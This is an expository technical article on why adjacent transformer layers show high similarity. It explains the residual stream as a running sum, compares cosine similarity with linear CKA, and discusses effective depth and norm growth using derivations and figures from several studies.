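# Why nearby transformer layers look alike: accumulation, norm growth and shared directions in the residual stream

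## The residual stream and the ways of measuring how alike two layers are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. To study what happens along the way, researchers often save the vectors after every layer and measure how similar different layers' vectors are. Neighbouring layers are usually very similar. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) scored the similarity between layers in sixteen language models on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average for adjacent layers was between 0.86 and 0.99 in every model.

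### A running sum

A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a second vector and adds it to the first. Write h_0 for a token's starting vector, its embedding, and h_l for the same token's vector after layer l. Then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_l

where f_l is the update, the part that layer l adds. Putting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives

h_l = h_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_l

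*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Its value at one point is a state. In this account, the stream does no computing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. Its state after layer 20 is a sum of 21 vectors, and its state after layer 21 is the same sum plus one more vector, so the two states share most of their terms whatever layer 21 adds.

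*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the terms of the sum are not independent. Each update is a function of the state that arrives at the layer, so removing layer 5 changes the input to layer 6 and therefore its update, which in turn affects every layer above it.

A layer adds to the stream twice. The attention part first brings in information from other tokens, and then the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write these as two additions with an intermediate state between them. f_l is the sum of the two.

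Some newer models do not follow the single-stream equation. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies models with "hyper-connections", which carry several parallel streams and mix them through learned matrices at every layer. Most tools for looking inside transformers are designed for one stream and do not transfer directly to these models.

### Where the normalization goes

Networks of this depth train badly unless something keeps the size of the vectors under control. That is the job of normalization. The older form, LayerNorm, takes a single vector v with d coordinates and computes

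LayerNorm(v) = γ (v − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those d coordinates, and γ and β are learned parameters. A simpler form, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction of μ and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm. Both operate on one vector at a time. The μ in LayerNorm is an average over the coordinates of one token's vector, which is a different thing from the average state over a whole dataset, and the two are easy to confuse because both go by the name of "the mean".

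The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition, an arrangement now known as post-norm. In a pre-norm transformer the normalization sits inside the branch instead:

post-norm: new state = Norm(state + output(state))

pre-norm: new state = state + output(Norm(state))

Here "output" stands for the output of either the attention or the feed-forward part. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares post-norm with pre-norm. At the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients near the output layer, so engineers had to begin with tiny learning rates and raise them slowly. With pre-norm they could skip this warm-up. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes pre-norm as the standard choice.

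Each part of a pre-norm layer works from a normalized copy of the stream. The model rescales the stream itself only once, just before the final prediction, so the length of h_l can change with depth, which matters when comparing layers. The normalized inputs do not reflect this change. For example, doubling every token's state before normalization leaves the output of an attention part the same.

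Some current models depart from the textbook arrangement. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), which covers sixteen pre-trained models, OLMo 2 normalizes the output of each branch before adding it to the stream, and Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each branch. In both models, the stream is still a plain sum.

### Cosine similarity and angular distance

The simplest way to compare two states of the same token is to measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is

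cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add up) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose states have only two coordinates, and a layer receives (3, 4) and adds the update (1, 0). The new state is (4, 4). The dot product of the old and new states is 3·4 + 4·4 = 28. Their lengths are 5 and √32, about 5.66, so the cosine is 28 / 28.3, or 0.99. If the layer produced (8, 8) instead, the cosine would still be 0.99, because (8, 8) points the same way as (4, 4). But the update would be (5, 4), which has length 6.4 and is longer than the old state. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the states, so in this example it is the same for an update of length 1 and one of length 6.4.

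Gromov and colleagues convert the cosine into an angular distance:

d(a, b) = arccos(cos(a, b)) / π

This distance is the angle as a fraction of a half-turn, so it is 0 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. In the example, the angle is about 8 degrees and the distance is 0.045. They do not expect the choice between distance and cosine to matter much, and for a single pair of vectors it cannot, since one is a function of the other. However, a cosine of 0.95 can make two vectors seem nearly identical even though they are 18 degrees apart.

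### Linear CKA

Another family of measures compares whole layers at once. The most common member is linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put forward for neural networks. Run n inputs through the model and stack their states after one layer as the rows of a matrix X. Do the same for another layer, with the inputs in the same order, to get Y. Subtract from each column its own average, which removes the mean state of the layer over the dataset. Then

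CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ around a matrix means the square root of the sum of all its squared entries.

The dot products between every pair of inputs in X form an n-by-n table, and those in Y form a second. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator of the formula equals the dot product of these two tables, with each flattened into a vector. Linear CKA is therefore a cosine between the two tables rather than between the states themselves. It is high when inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other, regardless of where the group as a whole lies in the space.

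If a layer gave every state in the small example a quarter-turn, so that (3, 4) became (−4, 3), the cosine would be 0 for every token, while CKA would be exactly 1. Which measure is appropriate depends on the purpose. Kornblith and colleagues wanted, among other things, to match layers between networks trained from different random starts. Coordinates in such networks do not correspond, so a measure that changed under rotation would be useless. Within one residual stream, all layers share the same coordinates, so a rotation between layer 10 and layer 11 is a real change made by layer 11, and CKA cannot detect it.

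The measures respond to changes in one of the two layers as follows.

| Change to every state in one layer | Cosine and angular distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all states by the same positive number | no effect | no effect |
| Multiply each state by a positive number of its own | no effect | changes |
| Rotate all states in the same way | changes | no effect |
| Add the same vector to all states | changes | no effect |
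| Stretch one coordinate only | changes | changes |

So cosine keeps the dataset mean and drops length, while CKA drops the mean and keeps the relative lengths of different inputs.

CKA also needs many inputs. Gahtan and colleagues generated random, unrelated states with 1,024 coordinates, and even with 10,000 samples the average score for neighbouring layers was 0.093 instead of zero. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use a corrected estimator whose value does not depend on batch size.

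### From single scores to a matrix

To make a layer-similarity matrix, a researcher runs one model over a set of inputs, saves the state after each layer, and scores every pair of layers. A 32-layer model gives a 32-by-32 table with 496 pairs of different layers, usually drawn as a heatmap with layer numbers along both axes. The diagonal compares each layer with itself, so it is 1 for cosine and CKA. The table is symmetric, so one half can be used for a second measure. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that make predictions from tabular data, plots linear CKA above the diagonal and cosine similarity below it.

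Two similarity matrices of the same model can still differ, because researchers make many choices before applying the formula, including which tokens to use.

- Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, compute a cosine for every token and then average the scores. One minus that average, for the input and output of a single layer, is their "Block Influence".
- Gromov and colleagues take only the final token of each text and average over 10,000 texts. In these models a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last state is the only one that depends on the entire text.
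- Gahtan and colleagues average the states of all tokens in a passage first, and compare the resulting vectors across 10,000 passages.

Averaging vectors is different from averaging scores. When vectors are averaged, a token whose state has a very large norm counts for more than the rest, and differences between tokens within a passage partly cancel out.

Researchers must also choose where in the layer to measure, because points inside a layer behave differently from points on the residual stream. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records eleven points per layer, which gives a similarity matrix with 352 rows and columns for a 32-layer model. In *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation* (2026), the outputs of the normalization and attention steps resembled the block's input less than the result after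 the residual addition did. This is expected, because the addition puts the input back into that result. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect in image-recognition networks with residual connections. Points after an addition resembled each other more than they resembled points inside the blocks, which produced a checkerboard pattern in the heatmaps.

The most obvious pattern in such a heatmap is a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this band, using both cosine similarity and CKA, in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words over several passes. Sometimes the band widens into a square, which Nguyen and colleagues named block structure. In a block, a long run of layers all resemble one another, even the distant pairs, and the similarity drops at the edge. They also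 found blocks in networks without residual connections, so a running sum cannot be their only cause.

*Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports an unusually sharp division between layers in a twelve-layer model of the same word-filling kind. The average CKA is 0.808 among layers 1 to 5 and 0.998 among layers 6 to 12. Layers 4 and 5 score 0.938 with each other, but layers 5 and 6 score only 0.162. Few heatmaps are this clear, and their colours can mislead. Gromov and colleagues, for example, rescale each row of their heatmaps separately, so the same shade stands for different distances in different rows.

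### Why researchers make these matrices

People mostly use layer-similarity matrices to look for stages of processing, which they infer from blocks in the matrix, and for layers they could remove, which they infer from high scores between neighbours. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) does some of both. It divides a model into three stages and uses the cosine similarity between adjacent layers to subdivide the middle one. It labels layers whose similarity exceeds 95% "idle", on the grounds that they contribute little new information.

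That inference depends on how high busy layers typically score. A score of 0.95 would be strong evidence of idleness if busy layers typically scored 0.3, but no evidence if they scored 0.95 too. Busy layers could well score high, since every state in a transformer contains the one before it. Gahtan and colleagues observe that when updates are small relative to the stream, neighbouring states will nearly coincide regardless of what the layer computes.

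## How similar layers look when each one only adds to a running sum

The simplest case is a stack of layers that share only the stream they add to. This case shows how much similarity addition alone produces.

### One layer

Take a state h and the update f that the next layer adds to it. Write r for the relative update size, ‖f‖ / ‖h‖, and a for the angle between the two vectors. The length of h does not affect the angle, so set it to 1, which makes the length of f equal to r. The dot product of the old state and the new one is then h · (h + f) = 1 + r cos a, and the squared length of the new state is 1 + 2r cos a + r². Dividing gives

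cos(h, h + f) = (1 + r cos a) / √(1 + 2r cos a + r²)

For the earlier example of the state (3, 4) and the update (1, 0), r is 0.2 and cos a is 0.6, and the formula again gives 0.99. Some other values:

| Relative update size r | a = 60° | a = 90° | a = 120° | Lowest value at any angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.975 | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
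| 1 | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.447 | 0 | −1 |

The direction of a small update has little effect on the cosine similarity between the old and new states. If h is scaled to length 1, the new state lies on a sphere of radius r around the tip of h. When r is below 1, the lowest possible cosine is √(1 − r²), which occurs where a line from the origin is tangent to the sphere. If a layer's update is 30% as long as the state, the cosine similarity therefore cannot be below 0.95, whatever the update's direction. Under the 95% cut-off that *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* uses, the layer would count as idle.

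Updates of this size are common. Gahtan and colleagues report the length of the update divided by the length of the new state for six models. Averaged over layers, this ratio ranges from 0.54 in the 12-layer Pythia-160M to 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. When r is this ratio, the lowest possible cosine between the old and new states is also √(1 − r²), so a layer with a ratio of 0.18 has a cosine of at least 0.98.

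### Many layers

Now suppose the stream starts from zero and every layer adds an update of the same length s, at right angles to all the others. The right angles are close to what chance would produce, because two unrelated random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

After i layers the state is f_1 + … + f_i, and by Pythagoras its length is s√i. For a later layer j, the dot product of the two states comes only from the i updates that they share, so it is i·s². Therefore

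cos(h_i, h_j) = i·s² / (s√i · s√j) = √(i/j)

Layers 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.71, and layers 30 and 31 have a cosine of 0.98. Yet layer 31 adds exactly as much as layer 2 did, in a direction just as new. The only difference is the length of the state it adds to, which makes its relative update size 1/√30, or 0.18. (In trained models the updates themselves tend to grow with depth, which works against this effect.)

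A starting vector h_0 makes the layers more alike, because every state contains it. If h_0 is c times as long as one update and orthogonal to every update, the cosine becomes √((c² + i) / (c² + j)). With c = 5, even layers 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0.98.

Linear CKA has an equally short formula, which Gahtan and colleagues derive. Suppose the updates of all layers vary across inputs in the same way, with a common covariance matrix Σ, and the updates of different layers are uncorrelated. Then the covariance of h_i with h_j is iΣ, again because only the shared updates contribute. The covariance of h_i with itself is also iΣ, and that of h_j with itself is jΣ. Putting these into the CKA formula gives

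CKA(h_i, h_j) = ‖iΣ‖² / (‖iΣ‖ ‖jΣ‖) = i/j

CKA here equals the square of the cosine, so it is lower than the cosine for the same pair of layers. It is 0.50 for layers 1 and 2, and 0.97 for layers 30 and 31.

### The heatmap without any stages

The table below compares the first layer and every eighth layer of such a stack. Cosines are above the diagonal and CKA values are below it.

| Layer | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
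|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both measures depend only on the ratio of the two layer numbers. Layers 8 and 16 are as similar as layers 16 and 32, although the second pair is twice as far apart. On a heatmap, the bright band along the diagonal therefore starts narrow at the first layer and widens steadily with depth. Layer 5 has a cosine above 0.9 with only one other layer, while layer 26 has a cosine above 0.9 with ten.

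In the late-layer corner, the wedge is wide enough to look like a block. The lowest cosine between any two layers is 0.81 among layers 21 to 32, compared with 0.29 among layers 1 to 12. By construction, every layer here adds the same amount of new content, yet a reader who interprets bright squares as stages would see one covering the last third of the model.

Unlike a true block, the wedge has no sharp edge. If each layer added an unrelated update of equal size, layers 5 and 6 would have a CKA of 0.83. Their CKA is only 0.162 in the twelve-layer masked model, so this kind of accumulation can't explain the drop between them.

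In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained the same small image transformer, DeiT-S, on two datasets and computed cosine similarities between all pairs of layers. On CIFAR-10, the smaller dataset, the late layers were all highly similar to one another, which they took as a sign that some of those layers are redundant and that removing them might do little harm. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, similarity fell off quickly as layers got further apart. Accumulation by itself makes late layers more similar, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of redundancy. But the architecture was the same in both cases, so accumulation does not explain why the results differ.

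They also prove that similarity to a given layer rises steadily as earlier layers get closer to it. Their proof assumes that the trained network moves its states along a shortest path. The running sum gives the same pattern without that assumption, because √(i/j) grows with i. We therefore can't use such a rise in a trained model to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues condense the whole matrix into one number. They take the average CKA of all pairs of layers that are k apart, call it ρ(k), and define the effective depth of a model with L layers as

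D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), with k running from 1 to L − 1

D is 1 divided by the average entry of the matrix. There are L − k pairs at distance k, so multiplying ρ(k) by (1 − k/L) gives the sum of their scores divided by L, and the denominator is the sum of all entries divided by L. D is 1 if all layers are alike, because every entry is 1, and L if all are unrelated, because only the L entries on the diagonal are nonzero.

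For the running sum, add up the entries layer by layer. Layer j contributes 1 for itself and i/j for each earlier layer i, counted twice because the matrix is symmetric:

1 + 2 · (1 + 2 + … + (j − 1)) / j = 1 + (j − 1) = j

The whole matrix therefore sums to 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2. Dividing L² by this sum gives

D = 2L / (L + 1)

This is the orthogonal-update reference. It is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2. Doubling the number of layers hardly changes it, even if every added layer contributes something entirely new. Completely unrelated updates give a 32-layer model an effective depth of 1.9, so that value does not show that the model uses only two of its layers.

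To check that the score can rise, Gahtan and colleagues computed it on artificial data with 32 layers, 1,024 coordinates and 10,000 samples. When they made the states of different layers orthogonal, D/L was 0.996, almost the maximum. Independent random states gave 0.258, because CKA on a finite sample stays above zero even for unrelated data. They then summed orthogonal updates to form the states, varying the ratio of update size to state size from 0.01 to 5. D/L for the states stayed between 0.031 and 0.056 at every ratio, while D/L for the updates was 0.258, the same as for independent random states.

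### Sixteen trained models

In the same calculation on sixteen language models, using 10,000 passages of educational web text, fifteen fell below the reference. The layers in those fifteen models are more alike than unrelated updates would make them. The table shows seven of the sixteen models. Its last column gives the adjacent-layer CKA that accumulation alone would produce, calculated as the average of i/(i + 1) over all neighbouring layers.

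| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Reference | Adjacent-layer CKA | From accumulation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1.15 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1.34 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
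| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

A running sum alone would produce most of the similarity between neighbouring layers in these models. The shortfall in effective depth is easier to see, at 20–44% of the reference in the fifteen models. Models from the same family have similar shortfalls: 40–41% for OLMo-2, 23–28% for Pythia and 32–44% for Qwen3.5. Gahtan and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to correlated updates. Gemma-3-12b's effective depth is 18% above the reference, but it drops below once they correct for a few extreme tokens.

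The shortfall depends on the similarity measure, however. With cosine instead of CKA, the average entry for a running sum is about two thirds, and the reference for 32 layers is about 1.46. Gahtan and colleagues also computed effective depth from cosines in a smaller check on different texts. Multiplied out, their results are 1.50 for Mistral-7B, 1.63 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.73 for OLMo-2-7B, all above that reference, and 1.31 for Qwen3.5-9B, which is below it. So trained layers are more alike than accumulation requires when measured with CKA, but on these figures that does not hold in general for cosine.

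### Models with random weights

An untrained transformer also adds its updates to a stream, so its layers should look alike too. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine trained models with copies of the same architectures with random weights. D/L was low in both, and differed by at most 0.018 between a trained model and its untrained copy. They conclude that architecture and initialization largely set the order of magnitude of D/L.

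For seven of the architectures, they repeated the measurement with five random initializations each. The standard deviation across the five results was at most 0.0002, and every trained model's result fell outside the range of its random copies. Training made layers more similar in the three Qwen3.5 models and OLMo-2-1B, and less similar in Llama-3.1-8B and the two larger OLMo-2 models.

In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, training lowered the effective depth from 1.51 to 1.08. Dividing by L reduces this change to 0.018, but it is almost half of the 0.92 that separates identical layers from the reference in that model. In Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the effective depth from about 1.1 to about 1.5. The comparison shows that D/L can be low without training, but not that training leaves the similarity between layers nearly unchanged.

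OLMo-2-1B was already about 40% below the reference at its first available training checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. OLMo-2-13B stayed 40–43% below from initialization to 5 trillion tokens. Pythia-1.4B moved steadily towards the reference, from 44% below at 2 billion tokens to 26% below at 300 billion.

### Changing the addition

We can also test what the addition contributes by comparing points before and after it, or by altering it. The earliest evidence comes from ResNet-62, an image classifier in which each block adds its output to its input. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA between all of its layers. Layers measured after an addition resembled each other, but layers measured inside the blocks did not, so the heatmap of CKA scores showed a grid.

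Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, found the same grid in ResNet-50 whether they trained it with labels or to recognize altered versions of the same picture. When they compared the two kinds of network, the activations inside the blocks differed considerably beyond the first few layers, but the states after the additions remained similar, so rather different contributions can evidently produce similar sums.

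Kornblith and colleagues also describe a case in which high similarity did indicate idle layers, in a plain convolutional network with no residual addition. They repeated the network's layers to make it up to eight times as deep. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. To test whether those layers were useful, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's output, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The evidence that the layers were idle comes from these classifiers as much as from the similarity heatmap.

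Bao, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *All are Worth Words*, compared ways of adding information to the stream in U-ViT, an image-generating transformer with long connections that carry the states of early blocks directly to late ones. They tried summing the early and late states, and also concatenating them, which places the two vectors end to end and uses a learned matrix to map the result back to the original size. Neighbouring blocks had high CKA with summing or with no long connection, but low CKA with concatenation, which also produced better images.

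Bao and colleagues explain that plain addition had no benefit because the late state already contains the early one as a term of its sum, so adding it again only increases its weight. Concatenation introduced a learned matrix that acts on the stream itself and can rewrite what has accumulated there. The running sum remained in the experiment, since every block still adds its outputs internally.

In a more direct intervention, Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works and multiplied the carried state by a constant γ at each of the two additions in a layer. With γ = 0.5, only a quarter of the old state remains after a whole layer. The results below are averages over two or three runs. A lower validation loss means better predictions on held-out text.

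| γ | Share of the old state kept per layer | Adjacent-layer CKA | Effective depth | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 3.35 |

The unmodified model's final loss is misleading because the model had begun to memorize its training text. Its best loss, earlier in training, was 1.56. The two models with the weakest carry never learned more than how often each character occurs, which alone gives a loss of 3.35. Similarity fell substantially only in the runs where training failed.

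Gahtan and colleagues take this as evidence that the carried state is a cause of the similarity, at least in this small setting. With γ = 0.75, the model trained well and its adjacent-layer CKA stayed at 0.95. If its updates had been equal in size and uncorrelated, losing almost half of the old state at every layer would have lowered the CKA to about 0.3. The layers' outputs must therefore have been far from uncorrelated, so the carried state was not the only source of similarity in that run.

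Larger experiments with hyper-connections, the design with several parallel streams and learned mixing, are evidence against the idea that a transformer needs similar neighbouring layers in order to train, which the failed runs might suggest. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, once with ordinary residual addition and once with four such streams. The inputs of neighbouring layers had clearly lower cosine similarity in the four-stream model. Its validation loss also improved, from 2.811 to 2.781, and its average accuracy on a set of benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 63.8%. With a single stream and learned weights, the results were slightly worse than the baseline.

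*Frac-Connections* (2025) tests a variant that uses less memory because it splits the existing stream into parts instead of copying it. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE model, adjacent layers were most similar with ordinary addition, less similar with this variant, and least similar with full hyper-connections. Both papers describe the high similarity under ordinary addition as "representation collapse". Zhu and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as a sign that each layer has more influence, while *Frac-Connections* interprets it as a sign of greater representational capacity. However, each layer in these designs reads its own learned mixture of the streams, so the inputs to two adjacent layers can differ even if the first layer adds very little. The better loss shows that the design works, but not that lower similarity is the reason.

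## Growing norms and the relative size of each layer's update

In most pre-norm transformers, the state gets longer as it passes through the layers. People often use this growth to explain why neighbouring layers look alike, and the explanation is correct if each layer's update has a fixed length, because such an update can hardly turn a very long vector. If the updates get longer too, growth can also make layers less alike.

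### What growth can change

Cosine similarity and linear CKA ignore overall scale, so norm growth can affect them only through the direction of the updates that produce it and the size of those updates relative to the residual stream state.

Write g for the growth factor, the length of the new state divided by the length of the old one. The old state, the update and the new state form a triangle whose sides are in the ratio 1 : r : g, so the law of cosines gives

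cos(h_(l-1), h_l) = (1 + g² − r²) / (2g)

This is the earlier one-step formula with growth in place of the angle between update and state. Suppose a layer makes the state 4.5% longer, so that g = 1.045. Very different updates can do this:

| Relative update size r | Angle between update and state | Cosine between old and new state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0° | 1 |
| 0.1 | 66° | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 83° | 0.982 |
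| 0.3 | 90° | 0.957 |
| 0.5 | 99° | 0.881 |
| 1 | 117° | 0.522 |

The growth is the same in every row, but the cosine ranges from 1 to 0.52. Neighbouring layers can also be similar when the state does not grow. With g = 1 and r = 0.3, the cosine is 0.955. A plot of state length against depth is therefore not enough to determine how similar the layers are.

Growth makes later layers more alike when it lengthens the state without changing its direction. If a layer doubles the state's length in this way, every later update of a given length is half as large relative to the state and turns it about half as far.

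### Updates of equal size

Men and colleagues derive the usual argument in an appendix to *ShortGPT*. They start from a result that Xiong and colleagues proved for pre-norm transformers with random weights: after L layers, the expected squared length of a state with d coordinates is between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d. The length therefore grows like √L. Their second premise is that each part of a layer reads a normalized copy of the state, so the length of its output does not depend on how long the state has become. With f for that output,

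cos(h_L, h_(L+1)) = (‖h_L‖² + f · h_L) / (‖h_L‖ ‖h_(L+1)‖) ≥ (‖h_L‖ − ‖f‖) / ‖h_(L+1)‖

The inequality holds because f · h_L is at least −‖f‖ ‖h_L‖, its value when the update points directly opposite the state. On the right-hand side, ‖h_L‖ / ‖h_(L+1)‖ approaches 1 like √(L/(L+1)), while ‖f‖ / ‖h_(L+1)‖ shrinks like 1/√(L+1). The cosine between the states of neighbouring layers must therefore approach 1 as L increases.

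The bound is quite loose at realistic depths. For updates of equal size s and a state of length s√30, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.80 between layers 30 and 31. If the updates are at right angles to one another, only the first term remains, which gives 0.98, the same value as the √(i/j) formula for a running sum.

Men and colleagues note that their analysis covers only models with random weights, so they also trained two models, one with pre-norm and one with post-norm. The layers' inputs and outputs were more similar in the pre-norm model. The post-norm run became unstable after about 26 billion tokens, so the comparison covers only the training before that.

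They also infer from the high cosine that a deep layer's role may be small, but they note that the last layer is a counterexample. Removing it from Llama2-7B raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention part gave 7.65, and removing only its feed-forward part gave 12.35. They suspect that the last feed-forward part acts as part of the output classifier. The derivation limits how far a layer can turn the state, but even a small turn can evidently have a large effect on the prediction.

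### Updates that grow with the state

The second premise may not hold after training, because a model can learn larger weights in its later layers. The updates then grow in norm along with the state.

Suppose that each update is at right angles to everything already in the stream. The dot product of h_i with any later state h_j is then just ‖h_i‖², because the updates in between contribute nothing to it. Dividing by the two lengths gives

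cos(h_i, h_j) = ‖h_i‖ / ‖h_j‖

For orthogonal updates, the cosine between two layers is the length of the earlier state divided by the length of the later one, so faster growth makes layers less alike. If the updates are all the same size, the length grows like the square root of depth, and the cosine between layers i and j (with i < j) is √(i/j). If each update is instead a constant fraction of the current state, the length grows by the same factor g at every layer, and the cosine between layers k apart is g^(−k) at any depth.

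The table compares the two cases, with g = 1.045 for the second.

| Layers compared | Equal-size updates | Updates that keep pace with the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.957 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| 30 and 31 | 0.984 | 0.957 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 30 and 40 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

With steady exponential growth, the bright band in the heatmap has the same width from top to bottom, and the wedge of similar late layers disappears. If the starting state and the updates all vary across inputs in the same way, apart from their size, linear CKA is the square of the cosine here too, which gives 0.92 for neighbours and 0.41 for layers ten apart. A 32-layer stack then has an effective depth of 2.11, against 1.94 for equal-size updates, and a 48-layer stack has 2.75, against 1.96. Effective depth keeps rising as layers are added, rather than staying below 2 as it does with equal-size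 updates.

If the same 4.5% growth comes from updates parallel to the state, every cosine is 1. The effective depth is also 1 if all inputs grow at the same rate. The curve of state length against depth is identical in the two cases.

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, the states of most tokens get about 4.5% longer per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, ending roughly five times as long. The first token follows a different curve. Much of the growth is built into the weights. The matrices that determine what each attention head writes to the stream grow at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The feed-forward parts of layers 30 to 43 also produce outputs that grow at about this rate when given the same kind of random normalized input. Their weight matrices do not grow nearly as fast, but the share of active neurons rises with depth over part of the network, which makes the outputs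 larger.

In GPT-2 XL, however, the updates must point partly along the state, because orthogonal updates of the same lengths would make its norm grow by much less than 4.5% per layer. The model therefore falls between the orthogonal and parallel cases, and its neighbouring layers should have a similarity above 0.957.

The state may grow because each layer receives only a normalized copy of it, which makes old content hard to erase. A layer would have to subtract exactly the right amount without information about the state's length. Writing new content at a larger size is easier, and it reduces the relative weight of the old content. But this cannot be a general rule, because in some of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models the states get shorter in the later layers, which is possible only if the updates cancel part of what is already there. In the smallest GPT-2 models, by contrast, growth speeds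 up with depth.

### Measured sizes and directions

Some papers that report relative update size divide by the norm of the state before the layer, and others divide by the norm of the state after it. The difference is small for small updates but not for large ones. For example, an orthogonal update 1.4 times as long as the old state is only 0.81 times as long as the new one.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran ten grade-school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B and divided the size of each layer's update by the size of the state before that layer. The state grew rapidly with depth, while the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts grew more slowly. The relative update size was fairly steady in the first half of the model. It then dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few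 layers.

The direction of the updates changed at about the same place. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each update and the state it is added to. The average cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative through the rest of the first half. It became positive around the middle. They interpret negative values as erasing existing content and positive values as strengthening it, but warn that a layer can write new features at the same time without affecting the cosine.

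The one-step formula implies that small updates pointing partly along the state barely change its direction, so neighbouring layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B should have very similar states. The cosines between neighbouring states are often close to 1 throughout the model. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of unrelated tokens' states to point in similar directions. But the two states they compare belong to the same token, and small updates alone would make those similar even if the states of different tokens pointed in all directions.

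The same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In the Qwen 3 models, the relative size of later updates is steadier, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contribute less than the late ones.

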